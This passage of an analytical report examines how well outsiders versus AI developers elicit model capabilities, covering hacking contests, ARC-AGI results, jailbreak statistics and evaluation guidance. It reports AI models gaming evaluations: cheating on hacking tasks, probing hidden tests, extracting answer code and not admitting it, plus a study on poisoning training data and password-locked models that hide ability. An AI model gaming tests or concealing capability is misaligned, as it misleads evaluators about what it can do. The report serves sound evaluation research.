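The datasets in the interview study give this some support. Of the 107 that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities and industry together, 19 from industry alone and 15 from open-source communities. So industry was involved in 47% of the 73 datasets that universities worked on. But industry here includes start-ups as well as frontier model developers. Only two of the 22 interviewees had worked on red-teaming during research internships. One of the study's two lead authors did the research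 as an intern at IBM, where the other works.

Authorship of some of the leading papers varies a good deal.

| Work | Authors | Link to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 attack with added strings | Four, including two Carnegie Mellon professors | Two Google DeepMind researchers joined a later version |
| PAIR | Six, including Alexander Robey and his two PhD supervisors | Robey had been a student researcher at Google |
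| StrongREJECT | Eleven, all at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | None listed |
| The attack on KataGo | A group including Tony Wang and Sergey Levine | FAR.AI lists Levine with both Berkeley and Google |

The link in the first row came too late to explain the discovery. Zou lists four authors, and the *New York Times* covered the attack on 27 July 2023. Wang's website lists two more, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who worked at Google DeepMind when they joined the paper. They may have improved it, but the original team had already found the attack. Kolter joined OpenAI's board, where he chairs the safety and security committee, in 2024, also after the discovery.

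Robey's case is harder to judge. According to his CV, he did a PhD at the University of Pennsylvania from 2018 to 2024 and worked at Google Cloud AI from June 2022 to February 2023. He also held a fellowship funded by Amazon in 2023, and he and colleagues from Pennsylvania published PAIR that October. He had been publishing on how to make neural networks withstand attacks since 2020, so he already had much of the relevant training before he joined Google, though he could have learned something there that helped. He later became a postdoctoral researcher under Kolter and a consultant to Gray Swan.

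His CV also shows why author lists are an imperfect test of the objection. Robey had left Google by the time PAIR came out, so his affiliation on the paper would not have revealed the placement. The eleven StrongREJECT authors may have similar experience that their shared Berkeley affiliation doesn't show. Affiliations can also mislead in the other direction, since a professor with a part-time post at a company may have learned the subject long before taking it.

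The kind of help also matters. A fellowship pays for a student's time but doesn't teach her elicitation. A company may also contribute resources that universities lack. In October 2025, Davies, Souly and others published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on poisoning, which means planting harmful documents in a model's training data. They trained models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness whatever the model's size. Few university groups could pay for training on that scale. The partnership may also have passed on practical knowledge, but researchers who already know how to run such an experiment still have a reason to work with a company, because they need the computing power.

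Tacit skill is most likely to be passed on through internships or close collaborations, and only some of these researchers have a record of either with AI companies. People can therefore learn to attack models well without working for an AI company, though it is unclear how much occasional contact speeds up the learning. University researchers are also corrected by supervisors, experienced co-authors and reviewers. A hobbyist working alone gets much less of this help, so the success of academics is only weak evidence that hobbyists could do the same jobs without further training.

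## When outsiders raised a model's measured performance

People outside a company have several times taken its model and scored higher than earlier testers did on capability tests involving hacking challenges or abstract puzzles. In each case they changed the harness, the prompts or the number of attempts, but not the model itself. These results are more telling evidence of skill than careers and job titles, which are indirect.

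### Two hacking contests

Petrov and Volkov tested their idea of paying outsiders for elicitation at two capture-the-flag competitions in March 2025. In each challenge, players must exploit a weakness in a system to reach a hidden string of text, called the flag. Hack The Box, which runs such competitions for people, provided the challenges. AI agents played without human help, on the same leaderboard as the human teams.

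The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges, lasted 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prizes. Palisade had aimed to make the challenges hard enough that an AI would solve about half. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of those were AI teams, which fielded seven agents because Palisade entered two. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, and the fastest of these came 20th overall, in the top 5% of registered teams.

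The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, started five days after the first ended. It is a large annual event with more varied challenges, and it had 62 of them that year. Only two AI teams took part, with four agents in total. The best agent solved 20 challenges and ranked 859th of 8,129 registered teams. About half of those teams solved nothing. Among the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge, the agent ranked just outside the top fifth.

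| Agent | Who entered it | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A start-up | 19 (rank 20) | 20 (rank 859) |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 (rank 21) | 5 (rank 2,496) |
| FCT | A frontier lab | 19 (rank 30) | – |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 (rank 33) | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (rank 34) | – |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 (rank 65) | – |
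| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 (rank 66) | 2 (rank 3,199) |
| Aider | Palisade | – | 3 (rank 2,953) |

Petrov and Volkov sent out 14 invitations to the first contest, and two led to an entry.

| Type of team | Came unasked | Invited | Accepted the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Start-ups in AI hacking | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Researchers | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Frontier labs | 0 | 2 | 1 |

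The organisers had expected the nine start-ups they invited to want the publicity, but none accepted and most never replied. Petrov and Volkov guess that these companies either work for particular customers and don't need public proof, or already get it from their rankings in bug bounty programmes. The open contest also attracted capable entrants whom the organisers had not thought to invite. These were the start-up behind CAI and three individuals, although the paper names only two teams from the individuals.

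### How much the contests prove

The most relevant entry for independent practitioners is Imperturbable, by James Lucassen, who spent 17 hours on the agent. He started from EnIGMA, a published hacking agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and wrote separate prompts for the two kinds of challenge. Most of his later changes to the prompts stopped the model from guessing the flag, made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy, or recommended tools that were easier for it to use. None of the changes he lists concerned refusals, so this was capability elicitation, not jailbreaking.

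The CAI team spent about 500 hours on its harness and solved the same number of challenges. Palisade solved as many using off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt about capture-the-flag challenges. It is therefore hard to say what either the 17 hours or the 500 hours added. No agent solved all 20 challenges, so the top four had almost no room to differ. At least two of those four relied on Claude Code, which means outsiders were using elicitation work that Anthropic's engineers had already done and packaged as a product.

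Because a frontier lab entered, the contest comes fairly close to a direct comparison between a developer's staff and outsiders. All three outside entries with 19 solves finished within 13 places of the lab's entry, FCT, and two of them finished ahead of it. However, Petrov and Volkov don't say which model FCT used, how long the team worked on it, or whether its members did elicitation for a living. With seven agents, some of the differences in rank may also be due to luck.

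The choice of challenges also helped the agents. To make it easy to take part, Palisade used only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code), which an agent can do on one computer. Attackers usually have to connect to other people's machines. About two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required such a connection, and Palisade had not designed its harness to make one. Its Claude Code agent fell from 19 solves to 5 in that event. The lack of a connection can explain only part of the drop, because around 20 challenges didn't need one. CAI solved 20 in the same event, so its 500 hours may have helped once the challenges were harder and more varied.

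Petrov and Volkov want more prize contests of this kind, which they call "elicitation bounties". They suggest that policy agencies pay for AI tracks at some of the hundreds of capture-the-flag contests already held each year. AI companies could use the results to check their own tests. The human teams also provide a comparison at no extra cost. Petrov and Volkov estimate from the Cyber Apocalypse results that the agents could solve half of the challenges that take a typical participant about an hour.

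The $7,500 bounty understates what the work would normally cost, though. If CAI had won all of it, it would have earned $15 an hour for the time it spent on its harness, before model costs. Such a bounty gets cheap work from people who already have an agent or who enjoy the contest. Hacking also suits this format unusually well, because a flag is either right or wrong and the released models did not refuse the challenges. An organiser could not hand out an unreleased model or sensitive biology questions in the same way.

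### Two hacking benchmarks with early scores that were too low

Petrov and Volkov justify their contests with two older cases in which a second team got much better results from AI models than the first. One is InterCode-CTF, a 2023 set of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges. Petrov and Volkov write that GPT-4o first solved up to 40% of them, and that Palisade reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation. But in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the source of the 92% figure, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues attribute the original 40 solves to GPT-4, an older model. They also dropped 15 challenges, most of which relied on internet resources no longer available.

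The team's own trials with GPT-4o on the remaining 85 challenges give a fairer comparison.

| Harness | Attempts allowed per challenge | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 1 | 26 |
| Close to the original | 10 | 43 |
| Improved | 5 | 79 |

Seventeen of the 53 extra solves required only more attempts. Allowing them seems reasonable when testing what a model can do, since *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, says that such challenges typically take trial and error.

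The other 36 came from simple changes. The original agent had ten turns and could see only its last five commands, with each result cut off at 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues showed it the full history and longer results, installed the tools it kept trying to use, and gave it 30 turns. They also had it write out its reasoning before each command and make a plan partway through. They got their best result, 81 solves, by having a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plan. When they undid several of the harness changes one at a time, this agent solved between three and eight fewer challenges each time. When the much smaller GPT-4o-mini did everything except the planning, the agent still solved 71, far more than GPT-4o had in the original harness. A more elaborate design that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than the simple one.

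A competent hobbyist could do most of this. But the team improved the harness on the same 85 challenges it used for the final score, which can inflate a result. Palisade entered an agent of this design, React&Plan, in both contests, which allows a rough check. The agent solved 14 of 20 unseen challenges in the first, above Palisade's target of half, but only 2 of 62 in the second. So the improvements carried over to new puzzles of a similar kind, but hardly at all to a broader and harder set.

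The model may also have seen some of the answers in its training data. The researchers suspect this because an agent working on one challenge once submitted the flag of another, and an agent asked to submit flags without solving anything got nine right. But this can't easily explain the rise from 26 to 79, because GPT-4o had the same training data in both harnesses.

The second case involves *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta. Two of the tests require exploiting errors in how a program handles memory. The best scores were 5% on buffer overflows and 24% on advanced memory corruption. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, described an agent called Naptime. According to Turtayev and colleagues, Naptime raised the two scores to 100% and 76%.

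Google is itself a major AI developer, so this was not a success for independent practitioners. But Glazunov and Brand wanted the model to reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher, which people can learn without training a language model. They also had a head start, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates their work back to mid-2023. Staff at another AI developer had produced the low scores, so working at one had not been enough to prevent serious under-elicitation.

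### An independent researcher's lead on ARC-AGI-2

On 3 February 2026, a system built by Johan Land, working alone, took first place on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps 120 puzzles unpublished for its leaderboard and runs the entries itself. Land's system solved 72.9% of them, while the next best entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2%.

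*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that first collects up to 29 answers to a puzzle, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from reading the puzzle as text and ten from looking at a picture of it. For the other 11, the model writes a program that computes the new grid. If the early answers mostly agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

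Land used different formats because the models tend to make the same mistake on a hard puzzle, so their most common answer is often wrong. A model given the puzzle as a picture is likely to make different mistakes from one given it as a table of numbers, which raises the chance that at least one answer is right.

The system then uses three runs of GPT-5.2 as judges to choose among the answers. Each judge reads all the answers and their reasoning, then picks a first and second choice. It may also combine parts of several answers into a new one. The first choice gets two points and the second gets one. ARC-AGI-2 allows two guesses, so the system submits the two grids with the most points. On the published puzzles, which have 167 test grids, this method got seven more grids right than a majority vote would have.

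Land worked out many of the details by experiment. He tried nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by about 10%. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, perhaps because the models then relied on shapes instead of processing the grid cell by cell. Short prompts worked better than detailed instructions on how to reason. Asking a model to keep improving its own answer made results worse, because its revisions kept the first idea. Many competitors were doing the opposite at the time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes loops that repeatedly refine an answer as the defining theme of that year.

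The result avoids the main weakness of the InterCode score. Land tuned his system on published puzzles, where it scored 76.1%, and it scored only about three points lower on the unpublished ones. Part of that drop occurred because OpenAI's privacy settings disabled tool use in the official run, so the models had to write their programs without testing and correcting them.

Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 for GPT-5.2 at its "x-high" reasoning setting, which scored 52.9%. Higher spending alone did not raise scores much. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle and scored 54.2%, and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro cost $30.57 and scored 54.0%. How Land used the models evidently mattered too.

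This is strong evidence that someone outside the labs can get much better performance from commercial models than their developers' own leaderboard entries show. Land describes himself as an independent researcher, which doesn't rule out earlier experience in the industry. His score also comes from combining models from three companies, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.2 can do alone. The lead was short-lived, too. Land notes that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% by itself, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

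### When the developer's own settings did better

The best case that lab knowledge matters comes from ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent clears and how many actions it takes compared with people.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games with two harnesses. ARC Prize describes its Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's model. The model can write notes in its replies and see them later, but the harness discards its private reasoning after every move and drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for the model. For Astra, it kept the private reasoning from one request to the next and replaced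 long histories with summaries, a process OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

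Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at the highest effort. The top-scoring Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. Treating the Standard result as Astra's maximum would have understated its performance by more than a third.

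OpenAI's own staff had found the cause two months earlier. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had puzzled them. They looked at its games and saw that it had to work out the rules again before every move. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, but the harness was deleting that reasoning. With retained reasoning and compaction enabled, the model's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

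#### Private knowledge or product feature?

This appears to support the view that people learn elicitation inside the labs. Bigio and Sanders knew how the company had trained the model, so they could recognise what was wrong with the harness. They also mention that a generic harness had previously dropped reasoning messages on another public benchmark, which suggests that outside testers make this mistake repeatedly.

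But both settings were already part of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI recommends them to outside developers. For GPT-5.6, a developer can retain the reasoning by sending back the identifier of the model's previous response. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the harness behind the 99.9% score uses documented features that any developer can call. ARC Prize left them out of its Standard harness because it wants to compare all models under the same conditions, and it now reports both scores.

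The case therefore shows the value of reading a company's documentation or talking to its engineers more than the value of having worked there. A tester who tried the model with and without each recommended setting would have found the difference. But only OpenAI can make its models' hidden reasoning available for reuse, so outsiders still depend on the company for that.

#### How outsiders got similar scores

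Several outside teams raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by other means, and one did so before OpenAI published its explanation. The company Symbolica AI reported 36% with Claude Opus 4.6 on the day the benchmark came out, using a main agent that delegated work to four others. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) later got 42.4% from the same model with a simpler harness built at Duke University.

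PRO-LONG writes every move and the resulting board to a log file, which the agent can search with its own code, so it doesn't need to remember its old reasoning. With GPT-5.5, the log raised the average score on the 25 published games from 24.0% to 41.2%. Agents that had the same log but couldn't write and run code scored 23.1% when they could only read files and 27.2% when they could also search them for patterns. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for a rival harness that scored 45.1% but used nearly six times as many tokens. With a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and a larger allowance of actions, PRO-LONG averaged 94.6%.

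Others have since reported even higher scores with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's official test. NVIDIA announced 100% for a system called AVO. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% across 25 games for an open-source toolkit, using a design based on PRO-LONG. The published code creates a new agent each time it needs more moves, so the agent has to rely on the log instead of its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize has not verified the 99.95%, and it isn't directly comparable with the 30.16% because the official test uses unpublished games and gives the model no code tools. The published games had also been available for months before Opus 5 came out.

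These results count for less if a person has built the solution into the harness. The Decoder reports that in early testing with Duke, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one with a hand-made harness. PRO-LONG is less open to this objection because its log works the same way for every game. Fox and colleagues also found large gains with PRO-LONG on NetHack, a long dungeon game with quite different rules.

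*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) reports a newer experiment on how much of the gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses depends on the developer's special features. Lencevicius changed one component of the Standard harness at a time and tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four published games. The model calls for this part of the study cost about $508. He works at Microsoft but presents the study as his own work.

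| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, doesn't invite notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises old turns, replays private reasoning, doesn't invite notes | 71.8 |

With summaries and notes, the model closed 86% of the gap without access to its earlier private reasoning. Any outsider can write a harness that prompts the model for a summary. Lencevicius also tested why memory matters so much, using a simpler task in which he gave a small OpenAI model a fact and then had the harness drop that part of the history. The model succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't. An agent can easily lose a rule it has worked out for itself in this way, because the current board may not reveal it.

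The exact percentages are uncertain. Each average comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also picked games where the gap was already large, so a different set of games could give quite different percentages. The study still makes it plausible that outsiders can recover most of the gain from the developer's features, at least for this model.

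Building a better harness is also harder than the successes make it look. Lencevicius cites a post by a competitor in ARC-AGI-3's public competition for open-weight models, who added one component at a time to a version of the harness that the latest prize winners had used. Almost every addition left the score unchanged or lowered it, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Another competitor checked the harness's original code and reported that the model's earlier reasoning, which the harness was supposed to keep, never reached the model.

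## What a capability measurement needs besides skilled elicitation

Those two ARC-AGI-3 competitors were checking how a harness worked, not just trying to raise a score. Such checks determine how much anyone can conclude from a result, and a person can be very good at eliciting performance from a model without ever doing them.

### Once, at some rate, or not at all

A tester may report that a model did something once, that it does it at a certain rate, or that it can't do it even when a skilled person tries hard. Jailbreakers mostly report single successes. A screenshot is enough to prove one, and contests often pay for the first successful jailbreak of a model.

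Sometimes a single success is all that matters. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. Such deletions are rare and easy to confirm, so a few may be enough, and the evaluator should worry mainly about missing some. Tests of safeguards are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI trying to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused.

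A company that releases a model without extra protections usually relies on the claim that the model can't do something dangerous. Eliciting the dangerous capability can only count against that claim, and a single success can refute it.

A single success also says little about the rate. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, about as often as the community prompts in *PrompTrend* produced harmful content. If someone makes 200 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

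1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If an attack works 2% of the time and people try it 200 times, it will succeed four times on average, and people post the successes. A striking screenshot can therefore come from an attack that fails 98% of the time.

Even the rate can mislead if it is an average over different requests. Suppose an attacker tries 100 harmful requests once each on two models, and each model complies with about ten. The first model always complies with the same ten requests and never with the others, while the second has a 10% chance of complying with any of them. After 50 tries at every request, the attacker has answers to only ten requests from the first model but to nearly all 100 from the second.

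Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested 100 harmful requests at different temperature settings. The average success rate per try stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the spread of successes across the requests changed greatly. They argue that researchers can't meaningfully compare a success rate from one try per request with a rate that counts the best of many tries, which would be like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

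A capability score depends on whether it counts tasks the agent solves at least once or tasks it solves every time. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will almost certainly solve it at least once in five tries, but it will solve it all five times only 33% of the time. One success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a working result, while an airline that lets the agent change customers' bookings needs it to succeed every time.

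Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails in 200 independent tries, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1.5%, but that may not be low enough. If the true rate were 0.5%, the tester would see no successes 37% of the time, while an attacker who made 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

These figures also apply only to the method the tester used. A tester who used only prompts on the strongly locked coding models in *The Elicitation Game* could have recorded failures for months, even though fine-tuning would have uncovered the ability.

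### How luck picks a winner

Suppose ten people each build a harness for the same model, and every harness has a true success rate of 50%. An organiser runs all ten on 20 tasks and announces the best score. Each harness solves ten tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 tasks. The best of the ten solves about 13.4 tasks on average, or 67%. The chance that at least one scores 70% or more is 45%.

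The organiser would have overstated what the winning harness can do by 17 percentage points, although nobody had cheated or made a mistake. If the organiser ran the winner again on fresh tasks, it would score about 50% on average, because its luck wouldn't carry over. Using 200 tasks instead of 20 would also help, by bringing the winner's average first score down to about 55%.

This example treats every task as a coin toss. In a real contest, all the harnesses tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so luck matters less. But the same problem arises without a contest when one practitioner tries 50 versions of a prompt on the same 20 tasks and keeps the one that scores highest.

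### What current guidance requires

Two sets of guidance cover most of what a tester must do about such problems. METR (2024) published example elicitation guidelines but called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on UK AISI's elicitation protocol and American draft guidance. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States.

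#### Held-out tasks

The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Testers explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80%, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. The Network calls tuning on the tasks that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

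Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. With 100 tasks, a tester might have 25 left for the final score, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would often score anywhere from 40 to 60%. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and recommends running each task several times and reporting the uncertainty.

#### Human baselines

A score of 10% may be impressive or poor, depending on how well people do on the same tasks. METR also uses people to check the tasks. If a model does suspiciously well, METR recommends changing the task and running it again only if it has a clear bug or new human tests show that it has become easier. Without this rule, anyone who wanted a low score could dismiss successes as flukes.

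The baseline needs checking too. Petrov and Volkov explain that in Palisade's hacking contests, the clock ran from when a player first opened a challenge until they submitted the flag, so the times may include breaks or work on other challenges.

#### Equal budgets

*Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, shows that a difference in time budget can easily be mistaken for a difference in elicitation skill. An OpenAI model's accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points when the auditors moved it from one harness to another, but raising the time budget for each task closed the gap. Someone comparing the two harnesses at the original budget might have concluded that one builder was far better at elicitation, when the other harness mainly needed more time.

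The auditors also found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents. A flawed benchmark can therefore rank agents correctly while understating every agent's ability. This matters much more when deciding whether a model is safe to release than when comparing agents in a contest.

#### A stopping rule

Testers need to decide in advance when to stop, because stopping at a convenient moment can bias the result. If an attack works 2% of the time, a jailbreaker who stops at the first success has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten tries, and could then report a success rate of at least 10%. A company that wants a low score can stop improving the harness early.

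Under METR's elicitation rule, the tester finds and fixes the main causes of failure on the practice tasks, then repeats. She can stop once she has dealt with every easily fixable problem and all the major types of failure. She can also stop after addressing the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. In a separate guide, METR hoped that a small team could do this much elicitation within a month, once it had the equipment and experience.

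Testers can also write down the whole plan first, which researchers call preregistration. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. The International Network goes further than most scientists would and recommends that testers draft and approve the report itself before they start work on the model.

#### False failures and false successes

METR distinguishes failures that an easy fix would remove from those that may be real limits. A failure is spurious if a bug cut off the instructions, or if the agent submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. METR allows testers to fix these problems even during the final test, or to count the run as a success. If a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, testers can try to improve its performance on the practice tasks but have to accept the failure in the final test. Other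 failures involve trade-offs. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but making it less careful might lower its score on other tasks.

Small faults of this kind can change a result considerably. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% on a measure that requires success in all five attempts at a task. They also cite a scoring bug in one of METR's task sets that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% weaker than it was.

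A success can be false because the model cheated. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating on its hacking tasks tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that weren't the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the rate at 14.1% of 475 runs for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute used a language model to find the attempts and regards its figures as minimums because that model may have missed some.

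Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. So UK AISI also has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

People who build harnesses sometimes cheat too. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, one company hid encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologised. Another uploaded the test files along with its agent, which it said was an accident. A third company's agent downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in its own instructions. This is the main danger in judging outsiders by their scores alone, because a high score can come from cheating as well as from skilled elicitation.

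#### Expert grading

A computer can check a flag or a multiple-choice answer, but not whether a long answer about laboratory work is right. Under StrongREJECT's rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, the grader is to include any errors in the explanation but not score them separately, and to give the higher score when in doubt. That may be reasonable for comparing jailbreaks, but a capability tester would need a grader who knows the subject.

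*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports that the choice of grader can change the conclusion even on the simpler question of whether a jailbreak worked, and that graders which split the judgement into parts agree better with people. The International Network recommends comparing any automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. Human reviewers are also stricter than many automatic tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the tests.

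#### Records others can check

The International Network recommends keeping full transcripts, along with the model version, code and settings. Testers should also label practice runs and final runs, and record the settings they tried and dropped, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a result is the best of two attempts or of 200. If they used a jailbreak, they should document the method and its effects.

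Testers also find many of the faults described above in transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts found refusals and faulty tool use. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains how to build software that searches transcripts for refusals, so that testers don't have to read them all by hand, and uses 40 hacking challenges as the example. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every run that a competitor claims as a success.

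### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026) ran into the limits of such rules in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

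GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
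|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

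METR normally counts cheating as failure, which treats the model as unable to do the task even though it may have taken a shortcut on something it could have done properly. Dropping the cheating runs avoids that mistake, but it assumes that the model was no more likely to cheat on hard tasks than on easy ones. It also left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. The resulting estimate of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test.

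METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is a claim about what the model can't do that rests partly on its developer's figures.

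A more skilled prompt writer could not have told METR which number to believe, but she might have reduced the cheating, since METR thinks the harness prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. She would first have had to notice it, though, and someone aiming for a high score has little reason to look closely at a successful run.

### What an organiser can add

An outsider skilled at elicitation may not need to do all of this alone. The table gives a rough division of the work between that person and whoever organises the test.

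| Requirement | What the organiser can do | What is left for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Keep them secret and run the final test | Tune only on the other tasks |
| Human baselines | Recruit and time people | Nothing |
| Equal budgets | Set the limits and enforce them | Build a harness that suits them |
| Stopping rule | Set a deadline and a list of checks | Judge which failures are still fixable |
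| Checks for cheating | Scan and read the transcripts | Keep answers out of the harness, and report odd successes |
| Expert grading | Hire the experts | Nothing |
| Records | Log every run automatically | Note what each change was for |

This arrangement already works in several cases described earlier. ARC Prize ran Johan Land's system on secret puzzles, and researchers replayed the Arena crowd's attacks under controlled conditions. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, which used jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, comes closest to pairing jailbreakers with a measurement team. The people who wrote those jailbreaks didn't need to know how to design the experiment.

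The case against dividing the work is that elicitation is largely a series of small experiments. The International Network calls it "fundamentally an experimental process", and UK AISI covers pilot studies, baselines, data leaks and prompt design in one checklist. Suppose a harness solves 10 of 20 practice tasks, then 13 after a change to the prompt. If the true success rate is 50% and the change did nothing, there is still a 13% chance of solving 13 or more. Someone who tries eight useless changes can expect about one to look this good. A practitioner who doesn't know this will fill the harness with changes that do nothing, or drop a good one after an unlucky run. An organiser who sees only the finished harness can measure how well it works, but can't recover the improvements its builder missed.

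To show that a model can do something, an outsider can hand over an attack or a harness, and other people can test it without knowing how she found it. But a claim that the model can't do something depends on how well she searched for ways to make it do so. METR wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and an organiser can't make that declaration for them.

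METR suggests that an organiser test the elicitation by having another team try to beat the score, or by running the whole procedure on a password-locked model. A reviewer can also read the failed runs and check whether each has a plausible explanation. METR expects attentive people without special expertise to recognise many of the fixable failures, such as a model that keeps giving up early. But a second team also needs skilled people and time, so the organiser saves little by hiring a first team that can't judge its own experiments.

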